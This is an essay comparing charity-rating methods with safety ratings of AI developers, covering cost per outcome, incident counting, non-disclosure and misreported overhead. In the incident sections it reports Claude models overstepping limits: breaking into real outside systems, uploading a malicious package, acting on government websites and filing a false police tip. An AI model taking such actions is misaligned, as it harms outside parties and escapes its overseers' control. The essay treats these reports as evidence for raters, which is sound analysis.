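A rater calculates the cost per outcome by dividing a program's cost by the number of results. A charity that spends $361,000 on handing out groceries and provides 100,000 meals has a cost of $3.61 per meal. Charity Navigator reports the same cost per meal in a published example, its *Impact Statement* for a food charity.

The benchmark is what someone who can afford enough food pays for a meal in the same county. A program scores 100 if its cost per meal is less than 75% of that price and 80 if it is less than 125%. If it costs more, it still gets 65 for reporting the figures. ImpactMatters explained in *New rating site aims to assess on‐the‐ground ‘impact’ of donations* that a charity is highly cost-effective if it delivers a meal for much less than the cost of buying one.

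The food charity missed the 75% mark but met the 125% one, so the local price must have been between $2.89 and $4.81. If it was $4.00, programs with different costs would score as follows.

| Cost per meal | Share of local price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $2.90 | 72.5% | 100 |
| $3.61 | 90.3% | 80 |
| $4.90 | 122.5% | 80 |
| $5.10 | 127.5% | 65 |

A score based on cost per meal is much more useful than an overhead ratio. A charity can't improve its score by reclassifying a salary from administration to programs, and hiring a manager who gets more meals out of the same food may raise it. But the scoring bands are wide, so a program that costs $4.90 per meal gets the same score as one that costs $3.61, even though $1,000 buys 73 fewer meals at the higher cost.

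The evidence is also limited. The food charity supplied its own figures, which covered only December 2020. Charity Navigator based the whole impact score on one program, which had to account for at least 15% of the charity's program budget, according to OnBoard's *Ratings Aren't Just About Financial Considerations*. A meal is also arguably still an output rather than an outcome. The calculation shows how cheaply the charity supplies food, but not how many recipients would otherwise have gone hungry.

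Under the current method, Charity Navigator compares a charity's cost per outcome with that of similar organisations and rates it as reasonable, borderline or unreasonable. It also considers whether the charity guessed, estimated or directly measured its results. Both are improvements, but *Impact & Measurement* describes 16 items, and 12 of them concern how a charity measures and learns, such as whether it trains staff in evaluation or shares unfavourable findings. Only four concern its results and what they cost. A charity with an excellent evaluation department could therefore do well on most of the list even if its program doesn't work.

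### GiveWell's calculation

GiveWell goes beyond counting what a charity delivers. For a program that distributes mosquito nets, its researchers want to know how many people would have died without the nets. As an invented example, suppose a $600,000 grant protects 100,000 young children for a year in a region where malaria would otherwise kill six in every 1,000 of them, or 600 in total. If trials suggest that nets prevent a fifth of these deaths, the grant saves 120 lives at a cost of $5,000 each.

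The researchers then adjust the estimate because some families won't use their nets, mosquitoes may be more resistant to insecticide than they were during the trials, and another funder might have paid for the nets anyway. To compare nets with a program that raises incomes, the researchers also have to judge how much extra income equals the value of saving a life. Reasonable people will disagree about that, but GiveWell makes the judgment openly.

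Charity Navigator avoids the problem by comparing charities only with others of the same type. This can mislead donors who haven't yet chosen a cause. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to highly effective charities, points out that the Navy SEAL Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation both received an impact score of 100. The first gives scholarships to military personnel in a rich country, while the second protects people in poor countries from malaria. Each may be excellent of its kind, but the identical scores don't show that a dollar does as much good at both.

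However, GiveWell's method is slow and works best when good trials already exist. It doesn't help a donor who wants to support a local theatre or a campaign for prison reform.

### Two hundred thousand charities

By September 2023, Charity Navigator had rated 209,503 charities but had scored only 5,954 of them (2.8%) on three or more of its four areas. Just 549 had scores in all four, and about 2,200 had any measure of outcomes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* (2023).

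Donors could easily miss this. After the wildfires in Hawaii that summer, Charity Navigator promoted 26 four-star charities working on relief. Sixteen had earned their stars on finance and accountability alone, and only four had an impact score. One of the four was the American Red Cross, whose top score came from its blood-donation program in 2018–19. Laura Andes, who ran Charity Navigator's programs, admitted to the Chronicle that this might not be ideal, but said she would rather mistakenly credit a charity with impact than wrongly give it a bad report.

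That policy favors charities over donors, and it would be harder to defend in a rating of AI developers, where a mistaken approval could put the public at risk.

Charity Navigator also could not rate the impact of many charities that did collect data. Operation Freedom Paws, which trains service dogs with veterans and others who have post-traumatic stress, surveyed its clients and found that they had fewer suicidal thoughts by the end of the program. Charity Navigator had no method for rating such programs and did not show results that charities reported about themselves. The charity received two stars, partly because its board had two independent members instead of three.

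In 2024, Charity Navigator commissioned the research organisation Rethink Priorities to find out whether a computer could fill the gap. The resulting study, *Impact ranking database*, took about 100 hours and considered three ways of scoring all 230,000-plus charities then on the site. Charity Navigator could afford about one full-time employee to build such a system and much less to maintain it.

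One option was to train an algorithm on charities that people had already scored. This would require many careful human evaluations, which Charity Navigator lacks, and the algorithm might still perform badly. Another was to have a large language model read about each charity and rate it. Rethink Priorities thought that the standard data, such as tax forms, contained too little information for this, and that gathering more from charities' websites would take too much work. The third was to score charities by the type of work they do, but existing categories are so broad that the health category contains both the Against Malaria Foundation and Mini Magic Therapy Horses.

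Rethink Priorities advised against all three. Even a low error rate would mean many wrong ratings, each of which could cost a charity donations and take staff time to correct. Rethink Priorities instead suggested a short, curated list of highly effective charities, which is close to what GiveWell does.

Language models have improved greatly since then, so the verdict on that option may be out of date. A better model could read every charity's website, perhaps cheaply, but it couldn't find out how many people a shelter had helped if the shelter had never recorded it. It also wouldn't settle what counts as success. Rethink Priorities could not find a workable definition of impact for arts charities, and it and Charity Navigator struggled even to think of examples that would clearly score high or low.

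### What is an outcome for AI?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates only nine developers, so it does not have this coverage problem. It is less clear which outcomes its panel would study.

The Index's "Current Harms" domain rests largely on benchmarks, despite its name, and one of the Index's reviewers said it was not fully representative. A benchmark score is closer to an output than to an outcome, like a food charity's count of meals. Calling such scores harms risks the same relabelling that Berger worried about among charities.

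Harm from AI is also harder to trace than help from a charity. A food bank knows roughly whom it fed, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whose model. Even if a model did write it, the fraudster might have written it just as well without help. GiveWell can rely on trials that compared villages with and without bed nets, but there is no comparable group of countries without AI.

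### Counting incidents

A rater could instead count known incidents, meaning occasions when a model did something harmful or clearly unintended outside a test environment. The trouble is that the rater only sees those that someone has noticed and made public. For incidents that a developer finds itself:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year, detects nine and publishes all nine. A careless developer has 40, detects eight and publishes two. A rater that counts published incidents will conclude that the careful developer is more than four times as dangerous, even though it had a quarter as many incidents. The careful developer could also improve its score by closing the team that looks for incidents.

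Two Anthropic disclosures show how awkward this can be for a rater. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

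A rating that simply counted reported incidents would lower Anthropic's grade for these reports, while a company that had never searched its records would keep a clean one. But disclosure doesn't prove that a company is safe. The incidents still happened, and Anthropic itself judged the models' behaviour in the security tests to be reckless. It also wasn't always quick to find the incidents. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

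Charity Navigator has a small version of the same problem. It gives the most weight to three accountability measures, one of which is whether a charity's tax return reports a material diversion of assets, such as a theft. A charity that discovers and reports embezzlement may therefore lose marks that a less watchful charity keeps. But another measure is whether accountants have examined the charity's books, so charities also get credit for checking for problems.

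AI raters could copy this by scoring how thoroughly a developer searches for incidents and how quickly it reports them, separately from how serious the incidents were. They could also consider what the developer changed afterwards, as when Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Incidents that outsiders discover deserve more weight in comparisons, because a developer can't avoid them by not looking. However, outsiders probably look hardest at the most famous companies.

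### What no catastrophes can tell a rater

For the worst harms, a rater might have no incidents to count. If nine developers have each operated for three years, 27 company-years without a catastrophe sounds reassuring.

We can estimate how reassuring 27 company-years without a catastrophe are by assuming that every company has the same yearly rate of catastrophes, r, and that they happen independently. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−27r), which is about 5% if r is 11%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate only if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so a rate of 11% a year is still just compatible with the clean record.

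The rule of three puts the upper limit on the yearly rate at about 3/n after n company-years with no events. For 27 company-years, the limit is 3/27, or about 11%. At that rate, the nine companies together would cause one catastrophe a year on average.

The true rate may be much lower than 11%, but any reasons to think so have to come from evidence other than this record. The nine companies would need 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or about 33 years each, for the record alone to bring the limit down to 1%. This also assumes that the risk stays the same. If newer models are more capable and more dangerous, the early years are weak evidence about the later ones.

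Comparing companies is harder still because each has only three years of records. The rule gives them all the same upper limit of one catastrophe per year, so we can't use clean records to tell the most careful developer from the most reckless.

### Near misses and controlled trials

Raters therefore need to measure outcomes that are more common than catastrophes but more closely related to them than benchmark scores are. Near misses are one possibility. The break-ins that Anthropic reported are good candidates because real safeguards failed and models acted on real systems, but the consequences could have been much worse.

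Near misses are more common than disasters, so a rater can learn something from a few years of data. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, and the ratio may differ between break-ins and biological weapons. The counts also have the same bias, since companies that look for near misses find more of them. The details are therefore probably more useful than the totals. For example, Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and a rater can ask other developers whether their models do the same.

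Researchers can use controlled trials to answer a narrower question: how much does a model help someone who wants to do harm? They recruit people without specialist training and give them a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. They randomly assign half to work with the model and half to work with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 20% of the first group succeed and 10% of the second, the model has doubled the success rate. Unlike a refusal rate, this comparison shows what people could have done without the model. GiveWell also considers what would have happened without the nets a charity provides.

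Such trials are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 people in each group, and a realistic laboratory task may take each person weeks. Trials that are too small will often show no clear difference, which a developer might present as evidence of safety. The harmless task may also be easier or harder than the dangerous one, and volunteers may not try as hard as a determined attacker.

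Results from AI trials also go out of date much faster than those from charity trials. GiveWell can use a trial of mosquito nets for many years, with adjustments, because a net does much the same thing wherever it hangs. A trial of an AI model applies to one model with one set of safeguards, and the developer may have replaced both before the researchers publish. Running a new trial for every release from nine developers would be impractical. A rater could save money by first testing the most capable model with its safeguards removed. If that model gave people little help with a task, weaker models probably would too, and the rater could spend its budget on the tasks where the help was substantial.

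## Rating organisations that disclose little

Few raters can afford to run their own trials, so most depend on what organisations choose to disclose, and many disclose very little. The rater must then decide what grade to give an organisation it knows almost nothing about. This was one reason GiveWell gave up on grades.

### GiveWell's three stars

For a little over a year, GiveWell gave every charity it examined between zero and three stars, because its followers kept asking for a quick verdict. In April 2010, GiveWell's *Charity reviews vs. movie reviews* defended the practice. It argued that audiences find film critics' stars useful, even though critics also rely on judgment and publish lists of the year's best films without having seen them all. Five months later, *Why charity ratings don't work (as of now)* announced that GiveWell would probably drop the stars.

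Charity evaluators had to decide whether to compare a charity with others in its field or with all charities. Doctors Without Borders stood out among disaster relief groups but was only better than average among global health groups. GiveWell had rated charities within their fields, which confused donors who simply wanted to help people. On a single scale, however, even mediocre charities working abroad would have outranked the Nurse-Family Partnership, an American charity that GiveWell thought outstanding. AI raters have less trouble with this because the developers they compare do similar work. The Future of Life Institute asks its panel to grade against absolute standards, so the best of the nine companies can still get only a C+.

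It was also unclear whether the stars reflected the quality of a charity's work or the case for giving it more money. GiveWell admired Aravind Eye Care System but thought it had limited use for extra donations. Three stars would have attracted money that might do more good elsewhere, while one star would have looked like criticism and might have put off existing donors. An AI grade can be similarly ambiguous, because a company choosing a model and a regulator choosing whom to inspect need different information.

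GiveWell's hardest problem was how to rate the vast majority of charities, which shared nothing useful about their results. If it had marked them "not rated", the few charities with low ratings would have been among the most open, and any charity that expected a bad rating could have avoided it by sharing nothing. GiveWell therefore gave zero stars to charities that shared nothing useful. Many people took this to mean that GiveWell had found their work to be bad, when it didn't know whether the work was good or bad. The confusion persisted even though GiveWell had modelled its stars on the Michelin guide, in which most restaurants have none and a single star is an honour.

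A reader suggested replacing the stars with "give", "don't give" and "wait". Holden Karnofsky replied that this would not solve the problem of charities that disclose nothing. If they got anything but the worst rating, he wrote, "every bad charity can improve (or safeguard) its rating" by staying silent.

Instead of zero stars, GiveWell planned to use phrases such as "Did not pass heuristics to qualify for further investigation", which are more accurate but harder to take in at a glance. GiveWell's current short list of recommended charities mostly avoids the problem, because a donor needs only one good charity and can ignore the rest. A list of only the best developers wouldn't work for AI safety, because the worst developers can harm people who never use their models.

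### Why good organisations don't force the rest to disclose

Economists have an argument that all but the worst organisations should disclose voluntarily. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can post its score on the door. If none does, customers assume that each restaurant is average, a 3. The restaurants with a 4 and a 5 therefore gain by posting. Customers now assume that the other three average 2, so the restaurant with a 3 posts as well. The remaining two average 1.5, so the restaurant with a 2 posts too. Only the worst restaurant has not posted, so customers can infer that its score is 1.

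*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that this unravelling depends on three conditions: disclosure must be cheap, customers must be able to trust what is disclosed, and they must draw the right conclusion from silence. In practice, most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless they have to. Lower-ranked business schools are less likely to show their rankings on their websites. Film companies hide some of their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't seem suspicious enough.

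Jin and colleagues tested the argument in a laboratory game with 324 people. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more if the guess was high. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 did not. They earned more by staying silent, because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers.

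The game lasted 45 rounds. Players ended up behaving as the theory predicts only when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Late in some sessions, the researchers told players how often people revealed each number, but this did not bring their behaviour into line with the theory. The public is in a worse position with AI developers, because when a company doesn't disclose what its safety tests found, nobody reveals it later.

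Jin and colleagues review other reasons for silence. A company may avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask for it, or fear that its disclosures will be used in a lawsuit. It may also worry that publishing good results this year will make silence next year look suspicious. For the same reason, an AI developer could decide not to publish test results for one model when it is unsure how the next will perform.

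How a rater should interpret silence depends on whether the organisation knows the answer. Many charities have never measured their results, so they have nothing to hide, and their programs may be no worse than average. A company knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, so its refusal to say is stronger evidence that it has none.

### Red flags and question marks

Some charity raters treat a refusal to disclose information as a warning sign. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance (2015) advised donors to avoid, or be extremely cautious with, charities that would not provide the information it requested. It had never given such advice in its decades of monitoring charities. Of five charities in recent fraud cases, four had given the Alliance no information, and the fifth had failed several of its standards. The Alliance puts a red exclamation mark on its reports about charities that don't disclose,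 but explains that not all such charities behave badly.

The following year, the Alliance named the ten largest charities that had refused to take part, including the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Wyland (2016) reports in *Top 10 Nonprofit Transparency Dodgers List* that the Alliance started with 20 charities and offered them a last chance to enrol, which some apparently took. Wyland considered the list sensational because these charities had only declined to answer one private organisation.

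Silence is fairly weak evidence of fraud. Wyland reports that about a third of the charities the Alliance contacts refuse to take part. If four fifths of fraudulent charities refuse and a third of honest ones do, a silent charity is about 2.4 times as likely as the average charity to be a fraud. If one charity in 1,000 is a fraud, then about one in 420 silent charities is. The four-fifths figure is itself uncertain, because at least three of the four silent charities behind it belonged to the same group of related cancer charities.

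The Alliance told donors to avoid charities that did not answer its requests for information, but not charities that failed its standards. This gave charities a good reason to answer, even if they expected to fail. It also meant that the Alliance could steer a donor away from a respected cancer institute while raising no objection to a charity with known faults.

CharityWatch can grade a charity from public records alone, but if those are unclear and the charity won't explain them, it sometimes gives a "?" instead of a letter. Readers are less likely to mistake this for a finding of bad work than they are with zero stars, but a charity that expects an F would still prefer the "?".

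### Do transparency seals work?

Raters can also reward disclosure separately from performance, as Candid does with its seals. A charity can earn the lowest seal in about 15 minutes by claiming its profile and giving its name, mission and address. The highest seal requires information on the charity's strategy, goals and results.

Harris and Neely (2021), in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*, found that charities with stronger governance and better performance tended to disclose more. They also found that charities with a transparency seal received 53% more in contributions the following year than those without one, according to Candid's *Research shows nonprofit transparency matters*. Candid's researchers later repeated the analysis with 148,786 charities and found a difference of 62% (Clerkin, Hollander and colleagues, 2025, *Do Nonprofits With a Candid Seal of Transparency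 Raise More Funds?*).

Fifteen minutes of form-filling seems unlikely to raise donations by more than half. Both studies controlled for differences such as size and fundraising costs, but a charity that bothers to get a seal may also have a more energetic director or a campaign planned for the next year. Clerkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect. Some of the benefit may also come from access rather than trust, because charities need a seal to receive donations through Apple Pay. And if the seal really raised donations by 62%, more than 23% of the charities would probably have had one nine years after the scheme began.

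Even charities that performed poorly received more donations when they disclosed more, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds*. This is encouraging if donors were rewarding honesty about bad results. But donors may just have seen a seal and assumed the charity was good.

Since 2026, Charity Navigator has displayed a similar signal with its ratings, either a "Complete Profile" banner or a note such as "3 of 4 beacons complete", according to NonProfit PRO's *Charity Navigator Announces First Key Ratings Updates Since 2020*. This should help donors notice when a charity has earned its stars on finances alone. The announcement gives no evidence that donors take the banner into account or that it leads charities to disclose more.

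### Silence in the AI Safety Index

For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent nine developers a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not answered. The winter 2025 edition also received five responses, which the Institute presented as a win for transparency (Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

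All nine companies still received grades, and the five that answered the survey took the top five places. Their average score was 1.83 on a scale where a C is 2.0, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and answering gives the panel more evidence it can give credit for. Taking part in the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain.

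That indicator probably matters little for most companies. If the panel weighted all ten indicators equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.07 points. But Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the indicator could have decided their order.

xAI fell from a D to an F when it stopped answering. The silence may have contributed, but the panel also criticised the company's published plans, which do not say what happens to a release if a model crosses a danger threshold. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, for example, and advises the company to build one. Readers could easily conclude that there is no such team, just as donors misread GiveWell's zero stars.

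For some indicators, non-disclosure does show that a company lacks what is being rated. A safety framework is a published policy, so a company that hasn't published one doesn't have one. The Institute leaves out other indicators, such as how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this information. This is fair to each company, but it lets developers keep a subject out of the ratings if they all stay silent about it.

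### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of how disclosure by AI developers has changed. Each edition scores developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), developers earned an average of 62% of the points for describing their models' capabilities, but only 24% of the points for describing risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the overall results so far.

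| Edition | Source of information | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers' own searches | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports from developers | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Reports from seven developers, searches for six | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, since developers published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their reports. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Even so, some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

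Only seven developers submitted reports, down from 14, although the researchers contacted more companies than before. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That argument is weak, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

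Wan and colleagues scored six developers that had not submitted reports, but left out ten others. Mistral and Microsoft both submitted reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, while Microsoft received no score. The researchers chose the six for their importance and to cover different regions and kinds of model, but a company in Microsoft's position could reasonably conclude that refusing to submit a report was the safer choice.

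Companies that disclose little can also lose points because the rater overlooks relevant information. For the six developers without reports, Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found information it had missed on an average of eight. They combined the results and let every company respond to its draft score, after which scores rose by an average of almost ten points.

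### Does the index reward paperwork?

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, objected that the first edition of the index measured documentation rather than openness. It called the index mostly "pay-to-win", because a company could hire people to write something about every indicator without changing what it did. By EleutherAI's count, publishing a model and its training data earned only three of the 100 points, even though this lets outsiders check a developer's claims. BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, lost points for not stating its policies on user data, which its developers had never collected.

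Some of the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z and so had a stake in its score, but several of their points were sound. The 2025 edition is stricter in places. For example, a developer must publish the code and prompts to get credit for a test that outsiders can repeat.

The results do not fit the pay-to-win charge very well. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI could easily afford the staff, yet they scored between 26 and 46, while AI21 Labs, a much smaller company, scored 66. Willingness to disclose seems to matter more than money. But EleutherAI's broader objection still holds, because a developer can earn a point for describing a practice whether or not the practice is good.

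### How to mark missing evidence

We can compare the options by imagining a developer that would pass six of ten safety checks and fail four. It can answer all ten questions or only the six it would pass.

| How the rater treats a missing answer | Developer answers all ten | Developer hides its four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the score | 60% | 100% |
| Counts it as a failure | 60% | 60% |
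| Counts it as a failure, but gives a quarter of a point for an admitted failure | 70% | 60% |
| Gives separate marks | Passed 6, answered 10 | Passed 6, answered 6 |

Ignoring missing answers is the worst option, because a developer can get a perfect score by hiding its failures. Counting missing answers as failures removes that reward but gives the developer no reason to admit a failure, which might bring bad publicity. Giving a quarter of a point for each admitted failure provides a reason, although a developer that failed every check and admitted it would score 25%.

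Separate marks are probably best for readers, who can see that the developer hid four answers without having to assume those answers were bad. But people who want a quick verdict may look only at the first number. If the rater needs a single grade, it could count missing answers as failures and print the number of unanswered questions beside the grade, as in "F, 8 of 10 questions unanswered". Readers could then distinguish it from an F given to a developer that answered every question.

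Raters also need a rule for organisations with a good reason not to answer. Wan and colleagues give a point to a developer that lacks some information but names the company that holds it, such as its cloud provider. They generally also give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about it. This is fairer than treating every gap as secrecy, but a developer could agree to a confidentiality clause to hide something.

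Other information would be dangerous to publish, such as how a company protects its models from theft. The Future of Life Institute publishes the survey answers in full, so a company can't safely share such details there. A rater could accept some answers in confidence, as the BBB Wise Giving Alliance does with charities' unpublished documents. More developers might then respond, but readers would have to trust the rater's account of evidence they couldn't see.

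## Checking what rated organisations report about themselves

An organisation can answer every question and still give wrong answers. Charity raters faced this problem because most of their ratings depended on charities' tax returns. RBC Ministries, a religious nonprofit in Michigan, raised more than $29 million in 2004 and reported spending nothing on fundraising. Its finance chief told CFO, a magazine for financial executives, that he spent some time helping donors with their gifts but did not track or report that time. RBC also did not count the cost of opening donors' envelopes.

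### Charities that raised money for nothing

Claims like this were common. The Overhead Cost Study, on which Gregory and Howard drew, analysed more than 250,000 Form 990 returns. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (2006), a paper from the study by Wing, Pollak and colleagues, found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs. So did a quarter of those with $1 million to $5 million in contributions, and nearly a fifth of those with more than $5 million. About 13% of nonprofits reported no management costs. Another 7% charged all their accounting fees to programs, although the form's instructions give these fees as an example of a management cost.

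In 2012, Scripps Howard News Service examined newer returns from nonprofits with budgets of at least $1 million. Of 37,987 nonprofits, 15,389 (41%) reported no fundraising costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. They included 48 of the 127 Goodwill affiliates, which reported raising $387 million. The share was 29% in the District of Columbia and 64% in Idaho, and differences in how easy it is to raise money are unlikely to explain that gap. The two studies don't show that the problem grew, though. One selected nonprofits by contributions and the other by budget, and a nonprofit with a large budget may get most of its income from fees.

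Neither 37% nor 41% is a rate of misreporting, because some charities correctly report zero fundraising costs. A charity may rely on volunteers to raise money, or receive all of it from one foundation. A correct zero can still be misleading, because Form 990 usually covers a single legal entity. Children's Memorial Hospital in Chicago reported no fundraising costs because a separate foundation did its fundraising, and that foundation spent almost $10 million to raise $17 million. *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) found that charities with support from related organisations were more likely to report zero or understated fundraising costs.

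### Two reports of one campaign

To estimate how many charities misreport their spending, researchers need a second record of it. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) used state files on telemarketing. Firms that telephone donors on a charity's behalf often keep most of the money, and some states require them to report how much they collected and how much they passed on. The charity is supposed to report the full amount as donations and the firm's share as a fundraising cost. It can hide that cost by reporting only the money it received, or by recording part of the firm's share as program spending.

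In one example, a charity spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a firm that collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and passes on the remaining $6,250, which the charity spends on programs.

| How the charity reports the campaign | Program spending | Total spending | Program expense ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | $66,250 | $115,000 | 58% |
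| Only the money it received | $66,250 | $96,250 | 69% |
| Half the fee recorded as programs | $75,625 | $115,000 | 66% |

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance requires 65%, so this charity would fail if it reported correctly and pass if it used either trick.

Keating and colleagues matched telemarketers' reports from eight states with 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits. In 27% of the returns, the nonprofit reported no fundraising costs or reported less in donations than its telemarketers had collected. In another 9%, it reported fundraising costs lower than the telemarketers' fees alone.

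These estimates are cautious in one respect, since a charity with plenty of other donations could hide a whole campaign and still pass the test. But the two sets of records do not always cover the same twelve months. When the researchers compared one year of campaigns with three years of the charity's figures, they still caught 14% and 4%. The results apply only to nonprofits that hire telemarketers, including many police and fire support groups. The researchers could also match fewer than half of the telemarketing records to a tax return.

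Anyone can make the same comparison for a single charity if its state publishes the reports. In 2004, a firm collected $724,945 for New York and Presbyterian Hospital and passed on $222,595, which implies a fundraising cost of $502,350. The hospital reported none and told CFO magazine that the amount was immaterial.

### Ratios that hardly move

Nobody files a second report on a charity's salaries or office costs, so Ling and Roberts (2024), in *Identical ratios*, looked for suspicious patterns in the tax returns. They examined 17,451 returns, mostly from large nonprofits, in which total spending had changed by at least 5% since the year before. The program expense ratio should usually change as well, because some costs are fixed. For example, a charity that delivers more meals does not need a second finance director. Yet in 23% of these returns the ratio moved by less than half a percentage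 point.

This happened more often at nonprofits where donations or executive pay had previously risen and fallen with the ratio, and at those with government grants. Most of the nonprofits with unchanging ratios had changed how they split several kinds of expense. They mainly changed the split for employee benefits, office costs and travel, where an outsider can't easily tell what the right split is. They seldom changed it for legal and accounting fees, which the form's instructions mostly assign to administration.

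These patterns suggest that some managers decide on the ratio first and then divide up the costs to fit. But probably fewer than 23% do so. Counting ratios within half a percentage point of each other as "identical" is generous, and some nonprofits may apply the same percentages every year out of habit. The link with incentives also disappeared among nonprofits that had repeated a ratio only once. Ling and Roberts call an unchanged ratio a red flag, and it is best used as a reason to ask for the time records.

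### Letting managers admit it

Researchers can also ask managers whether they misreport, but few would admit it to a stranger. *Item Sum Double-List Technique* (Krumpal, Jann and colleagues, 2018) describes a kind of list experiment that lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer. Researchers divide people at random into two groups and ask everyone for two numbers, one of which is the sum of their answers to a harmless question and the sensitive one.

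It might work like this for charity managers, using invented averages. The sensitive question is how far the charity understates its overhead, in percentage points.

| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Percentage of staff who work part time, plus the understatement: 42 | Percentage of staff who work part time: 31 |
| Second | Percentage of board members who are women: 45 | Percentage of board members who are women, plus the understatement: 54 |

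Because the groups are random, they should have about the same share of part-time staff. The estimated average understatement is therefore 42 − 31 = 11 points from the first question and 54 − 45 = 9 from the second, which average to 10. A manager who answers 42 might have 42% part-time staff and honest accounts, or 30% part-time staff and 12 points of hidden overhead.

Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa (2024) used this technique with nonprofit managers. They estimate that managers may lower their reported overhead ratios by about 10 percentage points (range 7 to 16). At that rate, a charity that reports 15% would be spending about 25%. The understatement is more than three times the largest fall in reported overhead that Lecy and Searing found after 1985. Relabelling could account for that whole fall, but only if it became more common over those years.

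The technique gives an average, so it can't distinguish between every manager hiding 10 points and half of them hiding 20. It also depends on managers trusting the researchers and adding correctly. Krumpal and colleagues note that a simpler version has sometimes failed to get people to admit to behaviour such as cocaine use. Still, the managers in the study by Kim and colleagues seem to doubt low reported ratios themselves. In a second experiment, which used short descriptions of charities, the researchers found considerable distrust of such ratios.

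### Mistakes, disagreements and deceit

Much of the misreporting comes from weak bookkeeping. In a survey of more than 1,500 nonprofits, Wing and colleagues found that barely a third tracked how staff divided their time in each pay period. Only a quarter of those with foundation grants correctly counted the cost of writing grant proposals as fundraising. At one of nine organisations the researchers examined in detail, the tax preparer had entered zero for fundraising on Form 990, although the audited accounts from the same firm showed more than $500,000, and nobody at the organisation had noticed almost a year later.

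That mistake made the organisation look better, but a mistake hurt another organisation. Its tax return left out the value of donated space and services, so its overhead appeared to be over 30%, compared with 12% in its accounts. A funder told the organisation it would not renew its grant.

Keating and colleagues also attributed most of the misreporting they found to a lack of accounting skill. It was most common at small nonprofits with simple accounts. The nonprofits whose telemarketers kept the largest share of the money they raised had the most to hide, but were no more likely than others to misreport.

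Sometimes there is no single correct figure for what a charity spends on its programs. If a fundraising letter also describes the symptoms of a disease, accounting rules let the charity count part of the letter's cost as program spending, under certain conditions. The American Heart Association added material on quitting smoking and learning CPR to its fundraising walks, which let it count part of their cost as program spending too. That material may well have helped people, and the Association had written guidelines for dividing such costs, but another careful accountant might have divided them differently.

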